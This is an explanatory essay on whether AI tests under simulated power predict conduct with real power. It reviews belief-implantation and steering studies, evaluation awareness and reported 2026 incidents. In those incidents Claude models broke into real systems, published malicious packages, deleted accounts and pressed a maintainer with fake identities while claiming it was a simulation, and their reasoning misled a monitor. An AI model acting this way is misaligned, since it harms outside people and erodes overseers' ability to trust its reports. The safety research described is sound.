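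In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deep such beliefs go. For each of 24 false claims, they had Claude write 20 system prompts that were as convincing as possible, and used the best one. One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. A model that believed this should use 450°F when it writes code for a smart oven, and allow for the extra heat when it estimates a bakery's maintenance costs. The prompted models generally passed such tests, but they often gave up the claim when a second model argued against it for four turns, or when the researchers told them to answer according to what they actually believed.

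A belief that lasts only until someone questions it may be enough for a short scene in which nobody does. But a high-stakes choice gives the model itself a reason to question whether the scene is real. The model might therefore believe in the scene while it answers routine emails, but stop believing in it just as it considers blackmail.

Sutradhar and Roger tried the direct approach with the blackmail scene, telling a specially trained version of the open model Qwen3.6-27B that the mailbox was a live corporate account. They put the text in different parts of the prompt and ran each version 120 times:

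| Where the text appeared | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 13 of 120 |
| In a special tag for facts | 8 of 120 |
| In the system prompt | 13 of 120 |
| In the user's message | 20 of 120 |

They found no clear effect, but the model was rarely suspicious to begin with. Without the text, it called the scene a test in only 5 of the 120 runs. Even if all five had switched from no blackmail to blackmail, the blackmail rate would have risen by only about 4 percentage points. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how the text would affect a model that is often suspicious.

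A small experiment came closer to believed power by changing what a model believed about its own abilities. In a four-day course project, a researcher told Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it was superintelligent, then had it play 30 text adventure games and respond to 400 harmful requests. In the games, it sought slightly more power and behaved slightly less ethically than the ordinary version, but the differences were not statistically significant. It refused harmful requests more often than the ordinary version.

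One piece of the model's written reasoning suggests why. The ordinary version saw no harm in complying because it decided it wasn't clever enough to write malware that could evade antivirus software, whereas the version that had read the superintelligence prompt thought it could. If that reasoning guided its choices, believing itself more powerful made the model more cautious, like the agent described earlier that cares only about real harm. The evidence is weak because the researcher picked out the most interesting reasoning and each version played each game only once. The prompt also invited role-play, so the model may have refused because it thought a superintelligent AI would.

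*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a far larger study, varied something similar by changing the scene. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models in 11 scenes. Each scene gave the model a chance to do something people wouldn't approve of, such as hiding a message from a chief executive that recommended discontinuing the AI. The researchers varied 12 features independently and at random, including whether the act would achieve its purpose, which is close to whether the model has power in the scene.

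The effect of each feature is the factor by which it multiplied the odds of misconduct. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, or 33% to 50%. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between its goals and people's, telling it not to do things people would disapprove of, and telling it to act independently or to consult people. Whether the act would work was not among the features with the largest effects.

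Random assignment makes this much better evidence than sorting. The evidence suggests that, for these models and fairly minor kinds of misconduct, power mattered less than instructions and conflicts. But a small effect could mean either that the model didn't care whether the act would succeed, or that it never believed the act would succeed despite being told so in the scene.

### Training a belief into a model

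A model may hold a belief more firmly if it acquires it in training than if it reads it in a prompt. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Rowan Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write many documents that treat a false claim as true, such as news articles, textbook passages or scripts, then trained a model on them. The model learns the claim the way it learned most of what it knows, from many texts that appear to have different authors.

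Slocum and colleagues used this method to train Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents for each claim, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. Most of the resulting beliefs held up in tests where beliefs instilled by prompting failed. In debates, the trained models often defended the claims with details from the invented documents. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference. The model's reasoning mentioned that 350°F was common advice for cakes and compared both temperatures, but its answer was still 450°F.

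Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law, rather than the true inverse square law, used the false law in physics problems. But it identified the error when asked to find one in a text that stated the false law. The model had something like the belief in only one of the two settings, so a tester who checked only the physics problems would have overestimated how well the training had worked.

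Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe to find any consistent difference inside the model between the implanted falsehoods and truths. It detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended. Some of the features the probe relied on were linked to hypothetical scenarios, so a model might store a few of these claims much as it stores a supposition. The difference might also come from the style of the invented documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

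For a simulated-power test, the claim might be that a certain company runs its payroll on a certain server. Training might implant this claim well, since it seems closer to a plausible news event than to a new law of gravity. But the model will also see the server, whereas Slocum and colleagues tested isolated facts about the world. A model could believe everything it had read about the payroll and still doubt that the server it was seeing belonged to that company.

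Retraining can also change the model that the tester wanted to study. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real, including invented ones such as a mineral called orrenite. The original Qwen3-8B gave an average probability of 0.8% that the invented things were real. After it was trained on documents about a single false claim, the average rose to 34%. Training a model to believe in a payroll server may therefore make it more credulous in general. Its policy may then differ from that of the model the company plans to release, so the tester can't use the single-moment claim to apply the result to that model.

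Sutradhar and Roger trained one model on documents about many false claims, placing each claim in a special tag before its document. They could then put a new claim in the tag and see whether the model treated it as true, without another training run. On simple questions, the share of answers that relied on the new claim without mentioning the tag rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

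The researchers added a second stage of training that rewarded the model for using the claim and penalised it for mentioning the tag. With this stage, the model kept to a false claim through two rounds of objections in 55% of conversations, compared with 47% without it and under 1% for the original model. But the reward could also have taught the model to keep quiet about the tag without believing the claim any more than before. For this reason, and because a model can simply go along with what it reads, the researchers don't say that the model believes tagged claims about its own situation.

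Sutradhar and Roger's training also changed how the model behaved before they told it anything about the scene. The untrained Qwen3.6-27B blackmailed Kyle in 121 of 240 runs (about 50%), compared with 33 of 240 (about 14%) after both stages of training. A tester who compared the untrained model with a trained one that had been told the scene was real could mistake this side effect for an effect of belief. To avoid this, she would have to give both versions the same training and vary only the claim, as Sutradhar and Roger did when they moved the text about the mailbox.

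### Changing the internal sense of being tested

Researchers can also use activation steering to try to change a model's belief without giving it anything new to read. They look for a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with being tested, then strengthen or weaken that pattern while the model writes.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) uses a method that Hua, Qin and colleagues developed to make models that recognise tests behave as they would in real use. The method starts with 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt states that the model is talking to a real user, and the other states that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference in the model's activations between the two prompts gives a direction, which can be used as a probe or added to the activations.

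The probe worked moderately well on all six models. Given a random pair of one ordinary conversation and one test prompt, it correctly identified which was which more than 70% of the time at the best layer. But the ordinary prompts came from real chats and the test prompts from published benchmarks, so the probe may have picked up other differences between them.

The probe's readings correlated only weakly with what the models said, at below 0.19 across all the models. This is perhaps partly because the models hardly ever mentioned a test: at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of suspicion. Pushing the activity towards "evaluator" made the models say more about being tested, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Pushing it the other way had less effect, because there was little such talk to remove. The direction can therefore influence a model's statements, but these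 results don't measure whether it changes what the model does with power.

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to act differently in tests. The researchers separated the direction linked to recognising a test from the one linked to choosing an action. Strengthening the first made the model act more as it did in tests, without a matching increase in how often it mentioned them. This shows that an unspoken sense of being tested can change behaviour, at least in a model trained to respond to one. When the model did write that it was in a test, doing so seemed to reinforce the change.

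The weakness of steering is that one direction can change several things about a model at once. The same paper took four steering methods from Anthropic's published reports on its Claude models and tried them on another model, Kimi-K2.5. Only one still worked. It used a direction from fiction to reality, and it changed how harmful the model was as well as how aware it seemed of being tested. If a tester used it to make a model treat a scene as real and the model then behaved worse, she couldn't tell whether the new belief or the added harmfulness was responsible.

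The researchers also found a direction that made Kimi-K2.5 seem more or less aware of a test, depending on which way they pushed. Harm fell at every strength they tried, in both directions. If the belief alone had controlled the harm, pushing in opposite directions should have had opposite effects. They suggest that the direction captured the model's tendency to talk about tests.

An article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for research into the inner workings of models, describes a tool that turns a model's internal activity into readable sentences. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model appeared to believe it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Sorting runs by stated belief would have grouped these cases with those in which the model had no suspicion.

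### How often current models recognise a test

Suspicion of being tested is now common enough among language models to interfere with safety testing. Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the test results unreliable.

Asking a model whether it is in a test is a poor way to measure suspicion, because the question may create it. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) makes this point about several earlier studies. A model that had taken the accounts for real might start to doubt them when asked about a test.

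Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, avoided part of this problem by comparing a model's answers about tests with its answers about real work. They collected records of AISI staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and had a language model summarise the tasks. They then simulated the same tasks, with another model playing the user and supplying the results of commands. They showed models one real record and one simulated record and asked which came from a test. The best model, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and most of the others did worse than chance.

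The models could still recognise scenes designed to tempt them into sabotaging safety research, even in the same simulation. They often explained that the situation was unusually sensitive and high-stakes. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly found that other models' suspicion depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the scene looked. A tester who makes the fake server more realistic may still have trouble explaining why anyone would give an AI such a dangerous job.

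In the sabotage scenes, Souly and colleagues also counted how often models raised the possibility of a test without being asked:

| | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (pre-release) | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |

These figures show how often a model mentioned that it might be in a test, not how often it acted as though it were in one. A model often mentioned the possibility, carried on with the task and later reasoned confidently as if the scene were real. The figures also miss any suspicion that the model didn't express. OpenAI's GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning.

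The simulator could also go back and try a different approach when a model became suspicious. In the final version of the conversation, the model might be convinced, or it might still be suspicious without saying so. Souly and colleagues expect this to have little effect with current models, because the simulator doesn't search very hard for a version in which the model voices no suspicion. A more persistent simulator could hide suspicion instead of removing it.

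They found no confirmed sabotage, though a model might have held back because it recognised the scenes as tests. They argue that suspicion caused by the task itself needn't invalidate a test if the same tasks come up equally often in testing and real use, since the model would then be equally suspicious in both. But a model with real access might mistake a dangerous real job for a test.

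## Real power mistaken for a simulation: the incidents of 2026

In 2026, several language models broke into real computer systems, and some of them wrote for hours that they were in a simulation. They were like the trainee who approves a real payment thinking she is in the practice system. If belief settles action, they should have behaved as they would in a drill, but this explains their conduct only if they believed what they wrote.

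Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how this happened to versions of its Claude model. The company had given them a standard security exercise called capture the flag, in which a model must find a piece of data hidden on another machine. Each model's instructions stated that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but set no limits on where it could look. The models could actually reach the internet, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises. They had received their usual safety training but ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's released products.

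Anthropic found three such incidents in July after reviewing 141,006 runs. In September, it added a fourth that the review had missed. The four incidents spanned seven runs, each involving 10 to 34 hours of work.

### What each model took its target to be

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. After failing for a long time, it came across a real company with almost the same name. In its reasoning, it described the website and its users as real, but it still downloaded their data and deleted an account. Anthropic researchers later cut off the transcript at various points and asked the model about its situation. It said 89% of the time that the company was real, and 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system. It thought the most likely explanation was that the company had an arrangement with the organisers of the exercise.

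Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library of code, hoping that its fictional target would install it. Fifteen outside machines installed it instead, and the model used a login leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Early in the run, it had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but according to Anthropic, it then talked itself out of this worry. It took the systems' date of 2026 as proof of staging and didn't recognise the organisations vouching for the security of its connections, but both the date and the organisations were genuine.

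The third model, an internal research model that Anthropic has not named, lost its target when the target machine shut down on schedule after 24 hours. It spent about 50,000 tokens, or word fragments, trying to work out whether the internet it could reach was real. It decided that it was inside a sealed copy of the whole internet and that neighbouring machines were targets for other contestants. It broke into one that belonged to an unrelated company. Much later it recognised that the company was real, declared it out of bounds and stopped.

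The model in the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, made a different mistake. It never described its surroundings as simulated, but 87% of its reasoning passages treated the outside machines it was attacking as part of the exercise. It had accidentally cut off its own target and tried eight times to give up, but a fault in the set-up kept the exercise going. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others.

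### Anthropic's two accounts

In its account of 30 July, Anthropic attributed the attacks mainly to the models' false beliefs and called them "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. The models had been told that there was no internet, and security exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target didn't prove that anything was wrong. Anthropic also noted that its most recent model had stopped when it realised its target was real. The company thought this might mean that more advanced models respond better, but warned against reading much into three uncontrolled cases.

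On this account, the incidents are a simple example of the single-moment claim. The models acted as though they were in a drill because they believed they were in one.

Anthropic revised this account on 9 September. It now thought it had been wrong to make such strong claims about its models' beliefs based on what they said. It found two failings: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep trying to solve the task even if this could cause harm. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had pursued a goal of its own, and none had tried to hide what it had done. It also signed an agreement for METR, which evaluates AI models, to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and records.

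Most of the evidence for the revision comes from replays. The researchers take the record of a run, change something in it and let the model continue from there, often many times. In longer replays, another Claude model simulates the outside world's responses.

### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet, the researchers showed separate copies of it each response the original had received, one at a time and without the rest of the record. The copies judged that 79% of the responses probably came from a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled a response as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. In 72% of its actions, it described what it saw as part of the simulation, and in the rest it did not address whether the system was real.

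That comparison isn't quite fair to the original, which had been told that it had no internet access. A good replica would also have produced many of the same responses, so each one was only weak evidence that the internet was real, but weak evidence adds up. Suppose that each response was only 1.1 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, and that each added new information. About 97 of them would take an agent from 99% sure that it was in a simulation to 99% sure that it wasn't. Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions. Many of the responses must have repeated earlier evidence, but an unbiased reader should at least have become less sure over time that it was in a simulation.

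The model's answers to questions moved the other way. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in about 88% of replays that its actions might affect real systems. This share fell to about 15% by the 250th action and was near zero when the model published the package. The software running the exercise condensed the model's long record into a summary two times. After the second summary, the share jumped back to about 40%, although nothing in the outside world had changed.

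Its answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary replies and 27% of notes that the researchers described as private. When it admitted some chance of harm, they asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it took back the admission and said that everything was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%. It once put the chance that its target was real at 5%, but when pressed, it called this a lazy hedge and lowered the figure to 1 or 2%.

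The planned action seems to have influenced the model's stated belief about whether the scene was real, and perhaps its actual belief. This motivated reasoning is also a problem for sorting runs by stated belief. If a model writes "this is a simulation" because it has already decided to attack, every attack will come with such a statement, even if belief played no part in the decision.

The statements can mislead software as well as people. Anthropic tested a monitoring system that reads a model's record and flags reckless actions. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the system to classify them as not real. When the researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about half.

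### Changing the evidence

A more direct test is to change the evidence and see whether the model's statements and actions change together. The researchers replayed Mythos 5 from just before it committed to its plan, adding details typical of a live system, such as real certificate information, in some runs and details typical of a fake one in others.

Realistic details raised the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real from about 11%, in unedited replays, to 88%. But it went ahead with actions outside the exercise in about 45% of replays whichever details it saw. At an earlier point, when it was only exploring, that rate stayed between about 74% and 89%. In one replay it wrote that the site looked real or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

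The researchers then added a line stating that the machine was a live host on the public internet, not a replica. With this line, the model never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

A large change in what the model wrote therefore made no clear difference to its actions, while an unambiguous statement made a very large difference. The agent described earlier, which acts only below a certain credence that its target is real, could show the same pattern. If it gains 9 by acting on a fake system and loses 1 by acting on a real one, its threshold is 90%. It can say that a target "might be real" at a credence of 5% or 60%, and it will act at both. Evidence that raises its credence from 5% to 60% will change what it writes but not what it does, and a plain statement that raises it to 99% will stop it. Such an agent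 responds to its beliefs, but it cares so little about real harm that it will accept a large risk of causing it.

Another experiment tested how long a restraint lasts. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in bounds, at varying distances from a harmful action:

| Steps taken by the model since the reminder | Replays in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
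| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The wording was the same each time, so a few steps of the model's own activity were enough to weaken it. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents.

For Opus 4.7, belief about permission mattered more than belief about reality. It already thought its target was real, so adding a record of a business registered years earlier barely changed how often it engaged with the company's systems, which fell from 69% of replays to 67%. A notice on the site saying that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was reading, such as browsing public pages. A firm prohibition in the instructions cut it to zero. These results are consistent with the claim that belief settles action, because an agent's beliefs include beliefs about what it is allowed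 to do.

### The model that stopped

The research model's decision to stop was the most encouraging part of the July account. When the researchers replayed it from the point where it recognised the real company, allowing up to ten further actions each time, it stopped in only 5.5% of replays. They then tried changing the evidence or adding a sentence to the start of the model's reasoning:

| Change to the record | Replays in which the model stopped |
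|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company made to look fictitious | 0% |
| Added sentence saying the scene is simulated | 0% |
| Neutral added sentence | 14% |
| Added sentence saying the scene is real | 100% |

How reassuring the 5.5% figure is depends on whether the model's decisions are independent. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If it tended to repeat its earlier decisions, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely.

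The added sentences show that what this model wrote about its situation could guide its actions. A neutral sentence raised the rate somewhat, but far less than a sentence saying that the scene was real. The result with the fictitious company makes it less likely that the model was obeying a cue to stop, with no belief involved, because there the researchers changed the evidence and added nothing to the model's reasoning. But a fall from 5.5% to zero leaves little room to see an effect.

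This model was biased too. During its long deliberation, it labelled 31% of the evidence as pointing to a real system, while separate copies that saw the same evidence piece by piece labelled 66% that way. At one point it noted that a security certificate exactly matched the genuine published one, which is very hard to fake. But even such strong evidence does little if an agent can always assume a better fake, and the model still concluded that it was in a replica. It reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays of the deliberation.

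Some of the bias seems to have arisen because the model had no way to quit the task. In another replay, the instructions said it could stop without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible, and it gave up every time within four steps of losing its target. When the researchers gave it unmistakable evidence, while it was deliberating, that the internet was real, it attacked nothing but always looked for another target that might be simulated.

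### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

The models in Anthropic's exercises had at least been told that there was no internet. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that its testers had deliberately switched on internet access so that models could download tools. They ran a security challenge between two simulated networks 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The testers catalogued 19 actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such action in nine of its 43 runs.

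In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. When the project's maintainer objected, the model used invented identities to press him to accept the code. He refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. A faulty prompt had made the model think that some versions of the task could not be solved within bounds, but it also behaved this way in other runs where it had what it needed to solve the task.

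The model's stated beliefs shifted during the attack. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes the technical report on the incident. The model first ruled out one method because it would cause real harm, then went back and forth over whether it was in a simulation. It eventually wrote, "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine", and continued. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), the model also described the project's maintainers as part of the simulation while describing other people in the same conversation as real. A model may therefore think that a website is real but that a person on it is an actor.

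AISI said in August that it could not be certain when the model understood that it was acting in the real world. It also planned a review with METR. On 23 October, AISI (2026) published an investigation of the part misalignment had played, and Anthropic published a separate analysis the same day.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the original exercise for AISI's investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often used invalid arguments to conclude that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was the most prominent case. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that the attack rate did not fall when the researchers stated clearly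 that the target was a real person not involved in the evaluation.

### Does timing explain the difference?

Two results from Anthropic's October replays appear to conflict. Infobae reports that before the attack began, the researchers added a warning to the model's notes that its actions could harm real people. The share of replays in which it started the attack fell from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers raised this only to 5%.

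The early warning increased how often the model held back, from 17% of replays to 87%, while the later evidence increased it only from 2% to 5%. Anthropic attributes the difference to momentum, meaning that after several steps the model became convinced from its own progress notes that its approach was sound, and it resisted later signs of harm.

Timing probably explains part of the difference. The fading effect of the reminder about scope supports this, and so does the drop in Mythos 5's acknowledgements of harm as its earlier run went on. But the two October edits also differed in that one put a warning about harm into the model's own notes, while the other supplied evidence about who the developers were. A model may trust its own notes more than a claim it finds on the internet. A warning about harm also gives the model a direct reason to stop, whereas it has to infer one from a fact about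 someone's identity.

Intervening early isn't always enough, either. In the September replays, realistic details changed what Mythos 5 wrote but not what it did, even though it had not yet committed to its plan. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would have to put the same sentence in the same place in the notes, once before the attack and once during it.

Momentum also complicates the idea that a belief state is a sufficient summary of the past. If the model's notes only make it more confident in its plan, they affect its action through belief. If it continues just because it had already started, whatever it now believes, its history affects its action directly, as with the clerk who hesitates because a replica once fooled her. This would not by itself be an effect of real power, because a copy on a replica with the same notes would have the same momentum.

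### The attack repeated in a simulation

The incidents were too few to show how often a model would act like this, so Anthropic built simulated versions. Another AI system simulated the outside world, and the only way to solve the exercise was to go out of bounds. The researchers counted runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into someone else's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1.

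Some older models did better than either of the newer ones. Opus 4.7 caused severe harm in 22% of runs, and the released version of Opus 4.6 did so in 21%. Mythos 5 therefore looks more like an exception than part of a steady improvement.

In every harmful run, the model wrote that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted the systems were real but decided the people were bots or actors. The newer models called the scene a simulation less often, and were less likely to cause severe harm when they did.

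Anthropic is unsure how far these results carry over to real systems. The models were right that they were in a simulation, and the messages they received may have sounded like a language model wrote them. The system playing the outside world was also trying to provoke misconduct, which probably raised the rates of misconduct. Anthropic also doesn't know how often real users give models impossible tasks with unclear limits.

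XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether the newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated.

Anthropic's September assessment contains good evidence that training can reduce the bias. While developing Mythos 5, the company tried exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It left them out of the final version, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now thinks that was a mistake. To test their effect, the researchers took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and trained it on a wider set of these exercises. It averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. But the researchers measured this in simulations too, so a model that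 had learned to recognise tests might also have scored well.

In the replication, models caused harm only when they said the scene was fake, so suspicion of a simulation went with worse conduct. Awareness of being tested could explain better conduct in the newer models only if they distinguished a hacking exercise, in which anything goes, from a test of whether they would stay within bounds. That is possible. As with Claude 3.7's biology test, what a model thinks its testers want can matter as much as whether it thinks it is being tested.

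Replays of the original incidents give mixed evidence of a general improvement. Opus 5 always declined to take the step that had committed Mythos 5 to its plan, but it almost never declined to attack the research model's neighbours. Mythos 5.1 held back in roughly three-quarters or more of replays at each of the three points tested.

### Hidden belief or indifference

There are two ways to understand Mythos 5's conduct. It may have acted on a different belief from the one it stated, writing "simulation" while something in it registered that the internet was real. Or its belief about whether the internet was real may have had little influence on what it did.

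The evidence for a hidden belief comes partly from tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. Of 234 actions for which Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated, 44 (19%) came with an internal sign that it was real. Signs of uncertainty were also slightly more common than in comparable passages. The tools' output is sometimes fabricated, and Anthropic calls the results inconclusive. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest. The model's private notes also suggest a hidden belief, because it admitted possible harm twice as often in them, but even there it usually denied that harm was possible.

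A hidden belief that the targets were real would not be enough to explain the attacks. If Mythos 5 secretly knew they were real, it must also have cared little about the harm. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it attacked in cases where it admitted that real people would suffer, which also suggests that it cared little, provided that the admission reflected what it believed during the attack.

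Complete indifference doesn't fit the results either. One plain statement that a machine was on the public internet stopped the original plan in every replay, and a warning in the model's notes cut the rate at which it started the GitHub attack to 13%. The best explanation is that belief in real harm restrained Mythos 5, but only weakly, because the belief had to be very firm and had to form before the attack was well under way. AISI's attempt to tell the model that its target was a real person may have failed because the model didn't believe it, or because the attack was already too far along.

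The screening-off equation is consistent with both readings. If the model acted on a hidden belief, a copy with the same belief should act the same way on a replica. If its belief about reality made no difference, the copy should act the same way even if it held a different belief about reality. None of these experiments tested whether actual power can affect what a model does other than through its beliefs, because nothing in the replays was real.

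The research model's run comes closest to a comparison between real and simulated systems. The model stopped on the real internet, but in simulated replays from the same point it stopped only 5.5% of the time. Something in the real system's responses may have led it to stop that the simulation could not reproduce, but chance alone could explain the difference. This was a single run, and the researchers chose the replay point because the model had stopped there.

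## What behaviour under simulated power shows about behaviour under real power

A tester can use an agent's behaviour on a replica to estimate an upper limit on how often it would misuse real power. Her estimate has to allow for the limited number of tests she can run and for the agent's beliefs on the replica not exactly matching its beliefs on the live system.

### From 300 clean tests to a limit on real misuse

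Suppose an agent goes through 300 independent tests and never misuses its apparent power. If its true rate of misuse in tests were 1%, the chance of 300 clean tests would be:

0.99^300 ≈ 4.9%

Higher rates would make a clean record even less likely, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the test rate is below about 1%. The 95% means that this method rules out the true rate at most one time in twenty.

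In real use, the agent's belief states will be somewhat different. If their distribution differs from the one in tests by at most 5% in total variation, and real power affects the agent only through its beliefs, the bound derived earlier allows the real rate to be at most 5 points higher. The real rate is then below about 6%. The general rule is:

real rate ≤ limit on the test rate + distance between belief states + effect of power apart from belief

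A limit of 6% applies to a single decision. An agent that misused its power in 6% of decisions would have about a 46% chance of misusing it at least once in ten independent decisions.

Running more tests lowers only the first term:

| Clean tests | Belief states differ by 5% | By 1% | By 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6.0% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 3,000 | 5.1% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 30,000 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

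A tester with 300 clean tests would gain far more from a better replica than from another 2,700 runs.

The tests also have to be independent. Suppose the tester writes ten scenes and runs each 30 times, and the agent always does the same thing in a given scene. She then has ten tests, not 300, and the limit on the test rate is about 26%.

### The distance nobody can measure

Nobody yet knows how to measure how much an agent's beliefs during a simulation differ from those it will have when it holds great power. A tester can't determine the difference from what a model writes, and she would also have to know the later beliefs in advance.

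A tester can still find a minimum for how much the agent's belief states differ between the live system and the replica. She can use any kind of act to do this, including harmless ones. If the agent checks a payee's details before 70% of payments on the live system and 60% on the replica, its belief states must differ by at least 10%, unless real power affects its behaviour in some way other than through belief. Equal rates would prove much less, since the beliefs might still differ in ways that affect whether the agent steals but not how often it checks details.

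One result suggests that even 5% is hard to reach. In the AISI study described earlier, the best model could tell a record of real work from a simulated one 62% of the time. If the two kinds of record are a distance t apart, then in at least (1 − t)² of pairs there is nothing to tell them apart, and the model can only guess. Its accuracy can't exceed:

1 − (1 − t)² / 2

For that to reach 62%, t must be at least 13%. This is the distance between records, and an agent in the middle of a task may miss differences it would notice when comparing two records side by side. But these were ordinary coding tasks, and scenes of temptation are easier to recognise.

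### Why misuse is stronger evidence than restraint

An agent that misuses simulated power while believing it is real has shown that it is willing to misuse real power. If it holds back instead, it may be trustworthy, or it may have realised that the power was simulated.

Suppose a tester starts with even odds that an agent is dangerous. A dangerous agent recognises her simulation 80% of the time and behaves well. The other 20% of the time, it believes the power is real and misuses it. A safe agent mistakenly does something that looks like misuse in 1% of tests. Seeing misuse should raise the tester's credence that the agent is dangerous from 50% to about 95%, while seeing restraint should lower it only to about 45%.

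Carlsmith complains in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that people who worry about AI often count bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard without counting good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. He is right that if misuse would raise the tester's credence, restraint has to lower it. But the two changes can differ in size, and here the increase from misuse would be about nine times the decrease from restraint.

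Repeated restraint is stronger evidence if each test has an independent chance of fooling the agent. In that case, ten restrained tests would lower the tester's credence to about 11%. If one flaw reveals either all ten scenes as simulated or none of them, the credence would still be about 47%.

Misuse of simulated power is also limited evidence, because it shows what the agent will do when it holds a particular belief but not how often it will hold that belief in real use. A scene written to provoke misconduct may combine pressures that the agent would rarely face in practice. The tester also has to rule out that the agent was playing a role.

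### An agent that thinks nothing is real

If an agent misuses power because it thinks the scene is fake, the misuse is much weaker evidence of bad intent, since an agent that wants to avoid only real harm might do the same. This makes Anthropic's simulated versions of the 2026 incidents harder to interpret, because in every harmful run the model called something about the situation fake.

The tester should still take such misuse seriously, since the agent may mistake real power for a simulation. If it makes that mistake in 2% of real cases and misuses its power in 80% of those, it will do real damage in 1.6% of real cases.

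To find out which kind of agent she has, the tester can repeat the scene and state plainly that the systems are live. If the misuse stops, belief in real harm restrains the agent. If it continues, either the agent doesn't care or it doesn't believe her. She can't rely on what the agent wrote the first time, because it may be motivated reasoning like Mythos 5's.

### Before and After

In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that no amount of testing can establish how an AI will behave once it can overpower its makers. They call the time when it can't kill everyone or resist correction "Before", and the time when it can "After". Developers need methods that work After, when they can no longer learn from failures.

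In one example, you are thinking of making a co-worker called Bob dictator of your country, so you first make him mock dictator of your town. This is a poor test, because Bob knows the townspeople are watching and could still beat him up and refuse him the job. As real dictator, he could order the army to intimidate parliament, which is very different from anything he could do in the town.

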